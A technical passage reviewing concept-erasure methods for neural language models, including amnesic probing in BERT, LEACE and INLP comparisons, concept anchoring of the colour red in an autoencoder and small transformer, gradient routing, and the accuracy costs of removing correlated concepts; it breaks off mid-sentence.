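Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2020 to test whether BERT uses the linguistic properties that probes detect in it. They ran INLP on the states of 100,000 words until a linear classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common class. They then passed the edited states to BERT's word-prediction layer.

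In the first version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which made its 94% accuracy before editing easier to reach. Removing dependency labels, which give each word's grammatical relation to another, lowered accuracy by 87.0 points. The drop was 81.8 points for fine-grained part of speech, 32.2 for coarse part of speech and 10.8 for named entities. Removing random directions lowered accuracy less in each case, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that all four properties are important for word prediction.

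INLP removed too many of BERT's 768 dimensions, 738 for dependency labels and 585 for fine-grained part of speech. In a second version of the test, which hid the target word, it removed 820 directions for dependency labels, more than the state has dimensions. The edited model and the random control then both scored 4.67%, presumably because the whole state had been erased and the model gave the same answer every time.

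*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the first version with erasers that remove fewer directions. For each class, mean projection removes the direction between the mean of that class and the mean of all the others. Mean projection and LEACE each needed 41 directions for dependency labels, 45 for fine-grained part of speech and 12 for coarse part of speech, compared with 779, 765 and 240 for INLP. Each cell below gives word-prediction accuracy after the edit, then after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any edit was 94.1%.

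| Property removed | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, random projections now hurt the model's performance more than INLP did, so the INLP result is not evidence that BERT uses those properties. Removing dependency labels with LEACE reduced performance by 7.3 points, less than a tenth of the original drop. This was still far more than the drop from removing random directions, so it still supports the original conclusion.

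Mean projection caused twice as much loss as LEACE on dependency labels, even though new linear probes reached only 14.3% accuracy after either edit. At least some of the extra loss is therefore probably due to damage, although nonlinear information could also explain part of it.

Both groups also tried to repair the edited model by giving it the correct labels. Elazar and colleagues attached a learned vector for each label to the edited state and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property could explain the original drop. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the test with dependency labels, accuracy recovered to 96.6% after LEACE and 87.1% after INLP.

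Recovery to 94% would be incomplete, because the labels also help a model with nothing removed. Elazar and colleagues found that adding the labels to such a model raised its accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so the recovered accuracy should be compared with about 97% or 98%.

The drop in average accuracy also understates the effect on the words that depend most on the concept. With the target word hidden, removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy on determiners, such as "the" and "a", from 82.3% to 16.6%, and on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT often predicted content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" instead of "and".

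The effect of removal also depends on the layer. With the target word visible, removing coarse part of speech at layer 11 caused a 41-point drop, although a probe could predict part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer. Early removals may do less damage partly because later layers repair it. After an edit at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, compared with 17 to 46 points after edits in the second half of the model.

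### Text prediction without part of speech

Concept scrubbing erases a concept from the hidden state again before every layer, which gives the model fewer chances to rebuild it. Belrose and colleagues used it in 2023 to remove part of speech from Pythia and LLaMA models, then measured how well the models predicted about 4.2 million tokens of new text. They compared LEACE with SAL (spectral attribute removal), which in effect orthogonally projects out all the differences between class means and doesn't preserve the overall mean. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

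The table gives the loss in bits per byte, so lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |

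Belrose and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. Removing random directions instead had little effect, which supports their interpretation.

The last column limits how much of the loss the missing concept can explain. A predictor that uses only frequencies and ignores the context has no information about the part of speech of the preceding words, yet it scores 2.66. Any solver without the concept could use the same frequencies, so the true floor must be 2.66 or lower. After LEACE, Pythia-160M scored worse than this, at 2.79. Its retained share is -7% against the frequency floor and would be even lower against a better floor.

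The share is negative for Pythia-160M. A model can't lose more than all of a concept, so the fixed weights must also work poorly on the edited states, which adds to any loss from missing part-of-speech information. The same applies to Pythia-6.9B. In LLaMA-7B, the share is 53% against the frequency floor, but this is an upper limit, because a good predictor without part-of-speech information would surely beat raw frequencies.

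The difference between the two erasers also suggests that erasure does damage beyond removing part of speech. Both make the class means equal in each layer's input, but in LLaMA-7B the loss rose by 1.04 bits with LEACE and by 2.55 bits with SAL. An experiment with SAL alone would have greatly overstated how much the model depends on part of speech.

### Negation and sentiment in BERT-base

Part of speech affects almost every word, so it is unusually demanding to remove. In a side experiment in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (April 2026), Billa tested narrower concepts: negation, sentiment, and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). Billa used LEACE to erase one direction for each concept at each of BERT-base's 12 layers. The control was the stricter kind, a random erasure matched for energy.

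Minimal pairs are inputs that differ as little as possible apart from the concept. Each cell gives the percentage by which LEACE reduced the distance between the two inputs in a pair, followed by the average reduction for random erasures. A negative number means the distance grew.

| Concept | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3.2 / -0.2 | 3.0 / -0.3 | 6.8 / -0.3 | 9.9 / 0.1 |
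| Sentiment | 2.6 / -0.3 | 3.2 / -0.7 | 7.2 / -0.1 | 6.8 / 0.1 |
| Entailment | 0.1 / -0.4 | 1.7 / -0.2 | 3.9 / -0.2 | 3.1 / 0.1 |

Removing the concept directions clearly reduced the distance between pairs more than removing random ones did, especially in the later layers, but the pairs kept at least 90% of their original distance. Not all of the remaining distance reflects the concept, because adding "not" to a sentence also changes its words and length. A small change in distance could also have a large effect on the model's answer. Billa describes the erased information as behaviourally relevant, but establishing that requires testing the model on a task as well as measuring distances between states.

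Billa also ran five tasks to check that each erasure mainly affected its own concept, and 8 of 11 checks passed. In one failed check, BERT had to fill in "not" or "never" in template sentences, which the unedited model did correctly 96.3% of the time. Billa attributes the failure to the task being too easy to reveal a drop. But a high score can still fall, so it is more likely that BERT can fill in these templates without the erased direction.

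Another failed check tested how well BERT ranked pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other. Averaged over the deeper layers, erasing negation slightly improved the ranking, which Billa attributes to the removal of misleading similarities between sentences. At layer 6, however, accuracy fell from 59% to 45.7%. If guessing scores 50%, the unedited model was only 9 points above chance and the edited one was below it, so a retained share calculated from these numbers would mean very little.

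### One concept, two tasks

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides the clearest evidence that a model can lose a concept on one task and keep it on another. That evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, and nobody has published a comparable test on a small one.

The researchers computed a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary, which shows how strongly a state inclines the model to produce that token now or later, on average over 1,000 texts. They then swapped the state's coordinates along two of these directions, such as those for "Spanish" and "French", and left everything at right angles to both unchanged. This edit replaces one concept with another instead of projecting it out, so the model should treat a Spanish passage as French if it relies on these directions.

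The test used eight short passages that never named their own language. After each passage, the model had to do one of four things, with the swap applied to the tokens of the question:

- When the researchers asked for the language of a Spanish passage, the answer changed from "Spanish" to "French".
- When they asked for a famous author in that language, it changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. "Hola" likewise became "Bonjour", and the peseta became the franc.
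- When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.
- When they inserted a French sentence and asked whether the passage switched languages, it still said yes.

Across all eight passages, the first two kinds of answer changed with the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two hardly changed. The language's name was equally easy to read from the model's states in all four tasks.

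All four tasks require information about the language in some form. The fluent Spanish shows that the swap did not completely overwrite the concept, although anyone who had tested only the direct question would have concluded that it did.

The difference may arise because the model uses separate representations of the language for naming it and for writing in it. Or, since the swap covered only the question, the model may have picked up the language from the unedited passage through attention when continuing that passage.

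A second experiment makes the first explanation more plausible. The researchers gave the model 11 passages with lines of roughly equal length. The model has to track how many characters a line holds to continue such a passage with correct line breaks. The researchers swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, this time at every position. The swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when it was asked for the line length, but did not change where it broke the lines when it continued the text.

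During the continuation, no number appeared in the readout. The model was still using the count, but in a form that these directions don't capture. Unlike this readout, a probe is trained, and one fitted to line length might well have found the count.

The researchers also measured how much of a concept's representation these directions hold. They took the model's average state when it was about to describe a concept, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the result into a combination of 16 token directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's combination brought the new concept into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so on 5%. Removing those 16 directions could therefore stop the model from naming a concept while leaving more than 90% of the variance in its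 representation.

### Does failure show removal?

If the edited model reliably scores higher on even one task that needs the concept than it could without the concept, some of the concept has survived. Failure is harder to interpret, because the edit may have damaged the model or left the concept in a form that the model doesn't use for that task.

Damage is a serious possibility, as random projections showed in BERT. One test is to replace the concept, as with flipping the gender direction in GPT-2, and see whether the answer changes to match. If China replaces France, for example, the answer should change from Paris to Beijing. In the global-workspace paper, the researchers swapped one argument for another in 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The model gave the answer that fitted the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the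 strength of the swap, which is far too often for general damage to explain.

The failed swaps were concentrated among concepts, such as small numbers, that were only weakly present along the chosen direction before the swap. The model may store these concepts elsewhere, so a failed swap doesn't show that the model makes no use of the concept.

Success on a task can also mislead if the floor doesn't account for a shortcut, such as writing the information down. In one experiment, researchers removed the ten most active token directions at each position, across a band of layers, and tested the model on school mathematics problems. The model did much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers attribute this to its ability to read intermediate results back from the text when it can't hold them in its state. A test of removal should therefore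 require a direct answer or count written working as another place where the concept can survive.

In the verb task, a model can take a shortcut by copying the number of the nearest noun. This scores 50% if that noun agrees with the subject in half of the test sentences and disagrees in the other half. If singular and plural subjects are also balanced within each half, neither the nearest noun nor the more common verb form predicts the correct answer, so an edited model that still scores 78% must be getting the subject's number from another source.

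## Giving the concept its own axis during training

Fraser and Wielopolski used Sparse Concept Anchoring to give the colour red its own axis in a small autoencoder. The method fixes a concept's direction before training and then trains the model to use it. Subtracting the component along red's axis disrupted red and left unrelated colours intact. By September 2026, Fraser had also placed red on a chosen axis in a four-layer transformer, but had not tested what projecting out that axis does.

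The argument for choosing the direction before training is that a search through a finished model can miss some of a concept's directions. Fraser (2026) points out in *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, the proposal for the transformer project, that no method applied after training can rule this out.

### How anchoring works

The autoencoder is much simpler than a transformer. An encoder turns a colour, given as levels of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, into a state of four or five numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the colour from that state. The network divides the state by its length before decoding it, so every state h has length 1, and its dot product with the chosen axis v = (1, 0, 0, 0) is the cosine of the angle between them.

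Training minimises the reconstruction error plus extra terms that control where the states lie:

- The anchor term, 1 - h·v, pulls examples that have the label "red" towards v. It is 0 on the axis and 1 at a right angle to it.
- The anti-subspace term, (h·v)², pushes every example off the axis, with or without a label. A related term, max(0, h·v), pushes only against the positive end.
- The separation term averages (hᵢ·hⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs of examples in a batch, which keeps the states from clustering. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, but a pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes only 0.00003, so the term affects only states that almost coincide or are almost opposite.

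The anti-subspace term pushes red examples off the axis too. Suppose that pure red has its label in 8% of its appearances, and let A and B be the weights of the anchor and anti-subspace terms. At a cosine of c, the average of the two terms for pure red is

0.08A(1 - c) + Bc²

This is lowest at c = 0.04A/B, or at c = 1 if that value is above 1. With equal weights, the minimum would place red at a cosine of 0.04, almost at a right angle to its own axis. The minimum places red fully on the axis only when B is 4% of A or less.

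Fraser and Wielopolski therefore change the loss weights during training. To reserve the axis, they start with strong repulsion to clear it, then reduce the anti-subspace term almost to zero by the halfway point while the anchor term becomes dominant. They could not find fixed weights that worked in any of their experiments.

The labels are deliberately sparse and unreliable. A colour with levels r, g and b gets the label "red" with probability

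0.08[r(1 - g/2 - b/2)]⁸

The chance of getting the label is 8% for pure red, 0.8% for an orange with levels (1, 0.5, 0), and zero for white. The same colour can be labelled on one appearance and not on the next. About 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09%) had the label.

The training set has only 512 different colours, each appearing about 188 times, so pure red gets its label about 15 times even though labels are sparse. Sentences in ordinary text rarely repeat, so labelling the same proportion of them would cover much less of a concept's range.

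### Removing red from the autoencoder

Fraser and Wielopolski removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the component along v from the normalised state while the model runs. Weight ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write and read the first coordinate. Ablation acts before normalisation, so the network rescales what remains to length 1.

They trained 60 networks of each of two designs. The anchored design only attracts labelled examples to their places, while the isolated design also pushes all examples off the red axis. For each design, they chose the most selective of the networks with the best trade-offs between accuracy, organisation and selectivity. The table gives the increase in mean squared error for these two networks, which reconstructed every listed colour almost perfectly before the edit.

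| Colour | Anchored, suppression | Anchored, ablation | Isolated, suppression | Isolated, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ablation damaged cyan in the anchored network because cyan, the opposite of red on the colour wheel, lay at the negative end of the red axis. *Experiment 2.8*, a report from the autoencoder project, explains that deletion affects the whole dimension, not just its positive direction. Pushing other colours off the axis solved the problem.

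Suppression left cyan undamaged, probably because the experiment used a one-sided edit. Plain projection deletes both ends of an axis, so it would be expected to damage cyan as well. An appendix to the paper defines the strength of the edit as α = max(0, h·v), which is zero for cyan, and subtracts α(h·v)v. As written, this also removes less than plain projection. It subtracts 0.81 from a component of 0.9, leaving 0.09, and removes the whole component only if the state is exactly on the axis. The undamaged cyan is therefore not evidence that plain projection is safe without a reserved axis.

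Fraser and Wielopolski expected suppression to raise the error on red by 0.25. A pure red state lies on the axis, so suppression moves it to the origin, where the decoder's output depends only on its biases. If that output is middle grey, the error is

[(1 - 0.5)² + (0 - 0.5)² + (0 - 0.5)²]/3 = 0.25

This is the error for one plausible default colour, middle grey, rather than the theoretical bound the paper calls it. No training state lies at the origin, so nothing makes the decoder output middle grey there. The anchored network turned red into dark grey, and a grey with all three levels at about 0.08 would give the measured error of 0.284.

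The predicted error after ablation was 1/3, the average for a colour picked at random from all possible colours. The isolated network's error was close to this, at 0.343.

In the same network, suppression gave an error of 0.21. The lowest error a pure grey can give is 0.222, when all three levels are 1/3, so the decoder's output must still have had a higher red level than the average of its green and blue levels. Some red information may have survived off the axis, or the decoder's default colour may have been slightly red. Comparing the outputs for several shades of red could help to tell which, because a default colour would be the same for all of them.

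Suppressing red in the anchored network was also more reliably selective than ablating it in the isolated network. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error after the edit. Over the 60 networks, R² averaged 0.95 for suppression (standard deviation 0.02) and 0.86 for ablation (standard deviation 0.15).

### Why the error grows with cos²θ

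Let θ be the angle between a state and the red axis. Plain projection moves the state by -cos θ v, a distance of |cos θ|. If the decoder is approximately linear, with a matrix J that converts changes in the state into changes in the output, the output changes by -cos θ Jv. Averaging the squared change over the three colour levels gives

error = cos²θ ‖Jv‖²/3

The factor ‖Jv‖²/3 is the error for a state exactly on the axis, which was 0.284 in the anchored network. A colour at 45 degrees to red should then have half that error (0.14), one at 60 degrees a quarter (0.07), and one at a right angle none.

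The prediction's weakest assumption is linearity. This is reasonable for small changes, but projection moves pure red to the centre of the sphere, where the decoder has had no training. The prediction would also change under the appendix's one-sided formula, which moves a state by cos²θ and so gives an error proportional to cos⁴θ.

Fraser and Wielopolski found that the square of a colour's similarity to red predicted its error with an R² of 0.99. But they calculated similarity from hue, saturation and brightness, and assumed that it roughly equals the cosine in the network, so the fit doesn't test the cosine law directly. It does show that damage decreases smoothly as colours become less like red.

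Ablation followed a cubic curve instead, with an R² of 0.98. Renormalisation may explain why. Write the original state as cos θ v + sin θ u, where u is a unit vector at right angles to v. Zeroing the first coordinate and rescaling moves the state to u, and the squared distance between the two is

cos²θ + (1 - sin θ)² = 2(1 - sin θ)

If the decoder responds equally to changes in every direction, a colour at 60 degrees to red should have about 13% of red's error (1 - sin 60°). A cubic law would give 12.5% and a quadratic one 25%.

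Fraser argues that anchoring makes the side effects of removal predictable, because their size follows from the geometry. For the edited state, this is true with or without anchoring, since projecting out v always moves a unit state by exactly |cos θ|. Anchoring helps by making the cosine small for unrelated concepts.

A limit on how much the output can change also requires a limit on how much later layers amplify a change in the state. If each of four layers can at most double a difference, moving the state by 0.1 can change the output by as much as 1.6. The limit on the output is therefore less useful in a deep transformer than in a small decoder, unless the layers amplify changes very little.

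### What normalisation does to the leftovers

For a state of length 1, the edited state h' satisfies

‖h'‖² = 1 - (h·v)²

In a model with normalised states, the length of a state after projection gives the size of the deleted component but not its sign. The sign hardly matters on a reserved axis, because red is at the positive end and other colours are near zero. After projection, pure red has a length near 0 and lime has a length near 1. A nonlinear probe can measure this length, so redness remains almost fully recoverable after plain projection.

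Fraser and Wielopolski raise a similar concern about ablation. It acts before normalisation, where unusually small values could reveal which inputs the network can no longer handle.

Rescaling the edited state to length 1 removes the clue given by its length but enlarges all the others. A state of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 to the axis has a length of √(1 - 0.81) ≈ 0.44 after projection, so rescaling multiplies what is left by about 2.3. If the state had a trace of red of size 0.1 along another axis, that trace becomes 0.23.

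| Cosine with the red axis | Length left | Enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 |

Better alignment leaves a smaller remainder, so rescaling the state to length 1 enlarges that remainder more. The remainder's direction alone then determines whether the state represents noise, another colour, or a consistent trace shared by all shades of red. Because the model's later layers have fixed weights, an enlarged trace is more likely to affect what they do.

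Fraser and Wielopolski attribute the variation in ablation to this rescaling. They suggested replacing the deleted part with an optimised constant. Fraser later reported that moving the deleted states to a chosen target solved the problem of variation between runs in the autoencoder. The choice of target also matters for removal, because if no other colour's states are found there, a state at the target must have come from red.

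Another intervention tested, repulsion, rotates a state away from the red axis and keeps its length at 1. One version takes every state whose cosine with the axis exceeds a threshold and moves it to the same lower cosine, such as 0.5. This creates a dense ring of states around the axis, which a probe can detect. A smooth version compresses cosines from 0 to 1 into the range from 0 to 0.5. It preserves their order, so a nonlinear probe can undo the compression. Repulsion changes the decoder's output but is a poor way to delete information.

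### Red in a four-layer transformer

Fraser's transformer has four layers, and its states are vectors of 64 numbers. It uses a simplified version of nGPT, an architecture that keeps each state vector at length 1. The model completes equations such as "red + blue = purple", in which each colour name is a single token. The 216 colours combine six levels each of red, green and blue.

In trials without anchoring, the model answered new equations with this vocabulary almost perfectly, whereas a vocabulary of 27 colours was too coarse for the task. A linear probe could recover the arrangement of the colours from their embeddings, even though the model had seen the colours only as arbitrary tokens in equations.

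In a 64-dimensional space, a random unit vector has a typical cosine of 1/√64 = 0.125 with any chosen axis. An unanchored model therefore encodes little of any particular concept on the first coordinate, so that coordinate is a good place to put red.

The labels now apply to whole equations. "Red + blue = purple" may have the label "red", but the label doesn't mark which of the five tokens is the red one. About 0.12% of training lines have the label. Pure red appears in 31% of those, and the ten reddest colours account for 85%.

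Fraser first averaged the anchor term over all the tokens. Red moved to the chosen axis, but the other colours moved with it, and when the first colour was red, even the states at the plus and equals signs pointed along the axis. Adding the anti-subspace term moved the other colours back away from the axis. Applying the anchor term only to the first colour helped more, but this wouldn't be possible in ordinary language, where nobody knows in advance which token holds the concept.

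The solution was to replace the average with a soft minimum called mellowmax. If the anchor terms at the n tokens are x₁ to xₙ, the pooled term is

-(1/ω) log[(e^(-ωx₁) + ... + e^(-ωxₙ))/n]

where ω controls how strongly it favours the smallest. The share of the pull that each token receives is proportional to e^(-ωx). Suppose that one token has a term of 0.2 and the other four have terms of 1. An average gives each of them 20% of the pull, but with ω = 5 the soft minimum gives 93% to the token that is already closest to the axis.

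This could reinforce a wrong choice early in training, but in the experiments it selected the right token. When either colour in an equation could trigger the label, the pull was applied to whichever one was red. The method separated red from the other colours as effectively as a version that was given the correct position. However, only the softest pooling setting gave reddish colours an intermediate alignment in every run.

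Anchoring had little effect on accuracy, and the share of exactly correct answers in every anchored version was within 0.02 of the unanchored model's. Linear probes could still recover the colour arrangement about as well as without anchoring, though that comparison was noisy. In a final survey of settings, Fraser could halve the training and drop the anchor term's schedule, but had to keep the anti-subspace schedule because a constant push with the same total strength lost the gradation between red and nearby colours.

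Fraser registered the hypotheses for each anchored experiment in advance, and several failed, which makes the successful results more credible. But those results show only that red reaches its axis. Nobody appears to have published a test that projects the axis out of this transformer, so the model's accuracy on red and non-red equations after removal is unknown.

### Red can exist outside its axis

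Removing the axis reserved for red could still leave red information in the model, because training doesn't confine red to that axis. The anti-subspace term penalises encoding other colours along the axis, but no term penalises encoding red in the other 63 coordinates.

The mixing task requires the model to store some red information off the reserved axis. White, yellow and magenta all have the highest possible red level, and the model needs those levels to mix the colours correctly. But white never gets the label "red", and the anti-subspace term pushes it off the axis. The model must therefore store white's red level along some other direction. If pure red also has a component along that direction, projecting out the reserved axis leaves that component in place.

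The anchor term limits how much of a state can lie off the axis, but only for the states it pulls. A state with a cosine of 0.99 to the axis has a perpendicular component of only about 0.14 times its length. In the autoencoder, each colour has only one state, so the limit covers everything the decoder receives. The transformer has a state for each token at every layer, and the soft minimum applies most of the pull to one or two tokens. To answer "purple", the model has to move information about red to the equals sign, where that information can lie along any direction.

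Another of Fraser's experiments shows that a transformer can store the same colour in more than one way. A model learned some equations that used colour names and others that used hexadecimal codes, such as "#f00" for red, but none that used both. It represented named colours as whole concepts and coded colours one level at a time. The two representations stayed separate even in a variant that learned to mix names with codes. Anchoring the name "red" might therefore not affect the representation of "#f00".

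Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that residual connections might let a transformer bypass an anchor. One could test this by projecting out the red axis, then training new probes on the remaining coordinates at every token and layer. Existing probes can still recover the colours from anchored models, but they could use the red axis too, so this result doesn't show whether the information is also elsewhere. An unanchored model with the difference of class means projected out would be a useful comparison, since anchoring is worth the extra training only if it leaves less information about red after projection.

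### What a removal test should score

Before the test, Fraser expected accuracy to fall to nearly random on equations involving red and to stay the same on the others. Picking one of the 216 colours at random is correct 1/216 of the time, or about 0.5%. But a model that has lost only the red level can still compute the green and blue levels of the answer. If the six red levels are equally likely, guessing among them gives the correct colour in 1 of 6 cases, or 16.7%.

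Suppose that accuracy on such equations falls from 98% to 20%. Against a floor of 0.5%, the retained share is 20%. Against the correct floor of 16.7%, it is only

(20 - 16.7)/(98 - 16.7) ≈ 4%

An accuracy close to 0.5% would be worse than 16.7%, because it would mean that the edit had also destroyed the green and blue levels. This could easily happen to pure red, whose state lies almost entirely on the axis. Subtracting the component along the axis may also delete the information that its green and blue levels are zero.

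The floor also depends on the choice of equations. Suppose one of the two colours is always pure red, mixing averages the levels and rounds halves up, and the six levels run from 0 to 5. The other colour's red level can be anything from 0 to 5, so the answer's red level is 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability. Always guessing 4 is then right a third of the time, so a model with 20% accuracy would be below the floor.

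Scoring the three levels separately would avoid much of this difficulty. If the removal succeeds, the model should predict the green and blue levels as accurately as before, and the red level no better than the best constant guess. Testing it on equations without red would show whether the edit also harmed predictions that don't involve red.

Fraser also plans a version in which the model judges whether a completed equation is true, with the aim of suppressing its ability to produce the answer but preserving its ability to recognise a correct one. This would be useful for a model that should detect harmful behaviour without being able to carry it out. However, success would also show that the concept had not been removed, because judging "red + blue = purple" requires knowing what red is.

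### Routing the gradients instead

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses imperfect labels to put a concept in a chosen place during training. Sparse Concept Anchoring adds terms to the loss but still lets every example update every weight. Gradient routing instead multiplies each weight's gradient by a mask, so that examples of the concept update only a reserved part of the network. Deleting that part after training should remove whatever it learned.

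Concept information leaks into the rest of the model mainly through unlabelled examples of the concept. For example, suppose a model's output for red is a + b, where a comes from the reserved part and b from the rest, and the correct output is 1. Both a and b start at 0. Labelled examples update only a, while unlabelled ones update both equally. If 8% of the red examples have labels and the two kinds are evenly mixed, b changes 92% as fast as a, so training ends with a ≈ 0.52 and b ≈ 0.48. Deleting the reserved part then leaves almost half of the concept.

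If the labelled examples come first, a reaches 1 before training gets to the unlabelled ones. The error is then zero, so the unlabelled examples produce no gradient and b stays at 0. Gradient routing can therefore work with missing labels if the reserved part learns the concept early enough that no error remains to train the rest. In real networks the separation can be less complete, because the two parts may learn different features that help with the same examples.

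Gradient routing and anchoring also give different assurances. With complete labels, gradient routing ensures that no example of the concept directly changed the remaining weights, but the effects of deleting the reserved part have to be measured. Anchoring gives the exact size of the change to each state, but examples of the concept may have changed all the weights. Fraser presents this predictability as anchoring's main advantage. For someone who wants to remove the concept, what the remaining weights and coordinates contain matters more, and that can't be inferred from the size of the change.

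### Named concepts and a residual channel

Another approach is the concept bottleneck model, which trains each coordinate of a middle layer to predict one human-chosen concept. The rest of the model bases its answer on these coordinates. The original versions need concept labels for all the training data. Fraser and Wielopolski's method needs far fewer labels because it specifies only the concepts that someone might want to remove and leaves the rest of the state unconstrained.

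A short list of named concepts rarely covers everything a task needs. Designers can add a residual channel, a set of unnamed coordinates that carry what the named ones miss. This improves accuracy, but information about a removed concept can still reach the output through the residual channel.

Suppose a task needs the red level x, but the named coordinate outputs only 0.8x. Training then rewards the residual channel for supplying the missing 0.2x. Setting the named coordinate to a constant removes 80% of the signal, but a linear probe can still recover the red level exactly from the remaining 0.2x. This remainder comes from the named coordinate's error, so a more accurate coordinate would reduce how much training rewards the residual channel for encoding red.

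Training the residual channel to have zero covariance with red would remove the 0.2x, but not any nonlinear information about red.

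## What stronger removal costs the rest of the model

If a concept is correlated with a task, removing every trace of the concept also removes information that the model needs for the task. No eraser can avoid this loss, although a better one can avoid damage beyond it.

### Two correlated labels

Suppose that a set of biographies describes surgeons and nurses. Half of the people are men. Of the men, 90% are surgeons, and of the women, 90% are nurses. A classifier receives edited states that contain no information about gender, so it has to call the same proportion q of men and women surgeons. For any q between 0.1 and 0.9, it misclassifies at least 0.9 - q of the men and q - 0.1 of the women. Its average error is at least

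[(0.9 - q) + (q - 0.1)]/2 = 0.4

and values of q outside this range do worse. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 60%, even if the original states identified every profession perfectly. With a weaker correlation, where 60% of the men are surgeons and 60% of the women are nurses, the limit is 90%.

Linear guardedness demands less than this. Let y be 1 for surgeons and -1 for nurses, let z be 1 for men and -1 for women, and let the state be h = (y, z). The average state is (0.8, 1) for men and (-0.8, -1) for women, so a linear eraser must delete the direction (0.8, 1). The only information that survives is the combination

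r = y - 0.8z

The remaining profession signal is 0.2 for male surgeons, -0.2 for female nurses, 1.8 for female surgeons and -1.8 for male nurses. Its sign still identifies every person's profession, but for the male surgeons and female nurses, who make up 90% of the people, it is only a fifth of its original size.

With noise, the smaller signal reduces overall accuracy. If each coordinate has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the sign of the first coordinate gives the right profession in 97.7% of cases before the edit. After the edit, the sign of r gives the right profession in 66.0% of cases. Accuracy falls to 62.3% for male surgeons and female nurses but rises to 99.8% for the two rarer combinations.

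The edit doesn't hide gender completely either. Without noise, r is 0.2 for nine men in ten and -1.8 for the tenth, so the men's mean is zero. The women's values are the same with the signs reversed. A threshold at zero therefore predicts gender with 90% accuracy. An ordinary correlation is enough to make the distribution so lopsided that a threshold can predict a linearly guarded concept.

### Why probes take task features with them

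A method that finds the concept with a probe can do more damage than the correlation between the concept and the task requires. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, under conditions that should favour the probe. The concept and the task have separate coordinates, and the concept's own coordinates separate its classes perfectly. The probe maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. If the task coordinates also predict the concept for the nearest examples, using them widens the margin, so the probe gives them weight.

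For example, let the first coordinate represent gender and the second represent profession:

| Group | Share of its gender | Original state | After projecting out the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 90% | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurses | 90% | (-1, -0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurses | 10% | (3, -0.5) | (0.8, -1.6) |
| Female surgeons | 10% | (-3, 0.5) | (-0.8, 1.6) |

A probe that reads only the first coordinate has a margin of 1. The probe tilts its weights to (2, 1) because this increases the margin to about 1.12. Projecting out (2, 1) then makes male surgeons and female nurses identical, so a classifier that read profession from the second coordinate can no longer distinguish them. The average man and the average woman still differ because of the two rarer groups. A second round of INLP would remove the only remaining direction, leaving nothing of the state. Projecting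 out the difference of class means instead of (2, 1) leaves a single coordinate whose sign still gives everyone's profession.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on what they call clean classifiers, which they trained on examples with only one value of the concept so that the classifiers had no reason to use it. Ideally, removing the concept should leave such a classifier unchanged. They used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to detect contradictions (with negation words as the concept), detect whether a tweet mentions another user (with gender), and classify a tweet's sentiment (with race). A fourth task used synthetic text and the sum of GloVe word vectors.

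The experiments also varied how often the task and concept labels agreed. On contradictions, INLP eventually reduced the clean classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation except zero. Accuracy fell below 60% on the two tweet tasks and to 50% on synthetic text, where it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping earlier didn't solve the problem. With 80% agreement on the synthetic text, task accuracy began to drop at about the seventh projection. By then, changing the concept in a sentence moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal. INLP had mixed concept information into the coordinates that the classifier used.

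Adversarial removal, which trains the model's representation to defeat a probe, had the opposite weakness: it left much of the concept in place. To measure how much a classifier relied on the concept, Kumar and colleagues compared its accuracy with a clean classifier's on the examples that break the usual correlation, such as male nurses. Their spuriousness score is

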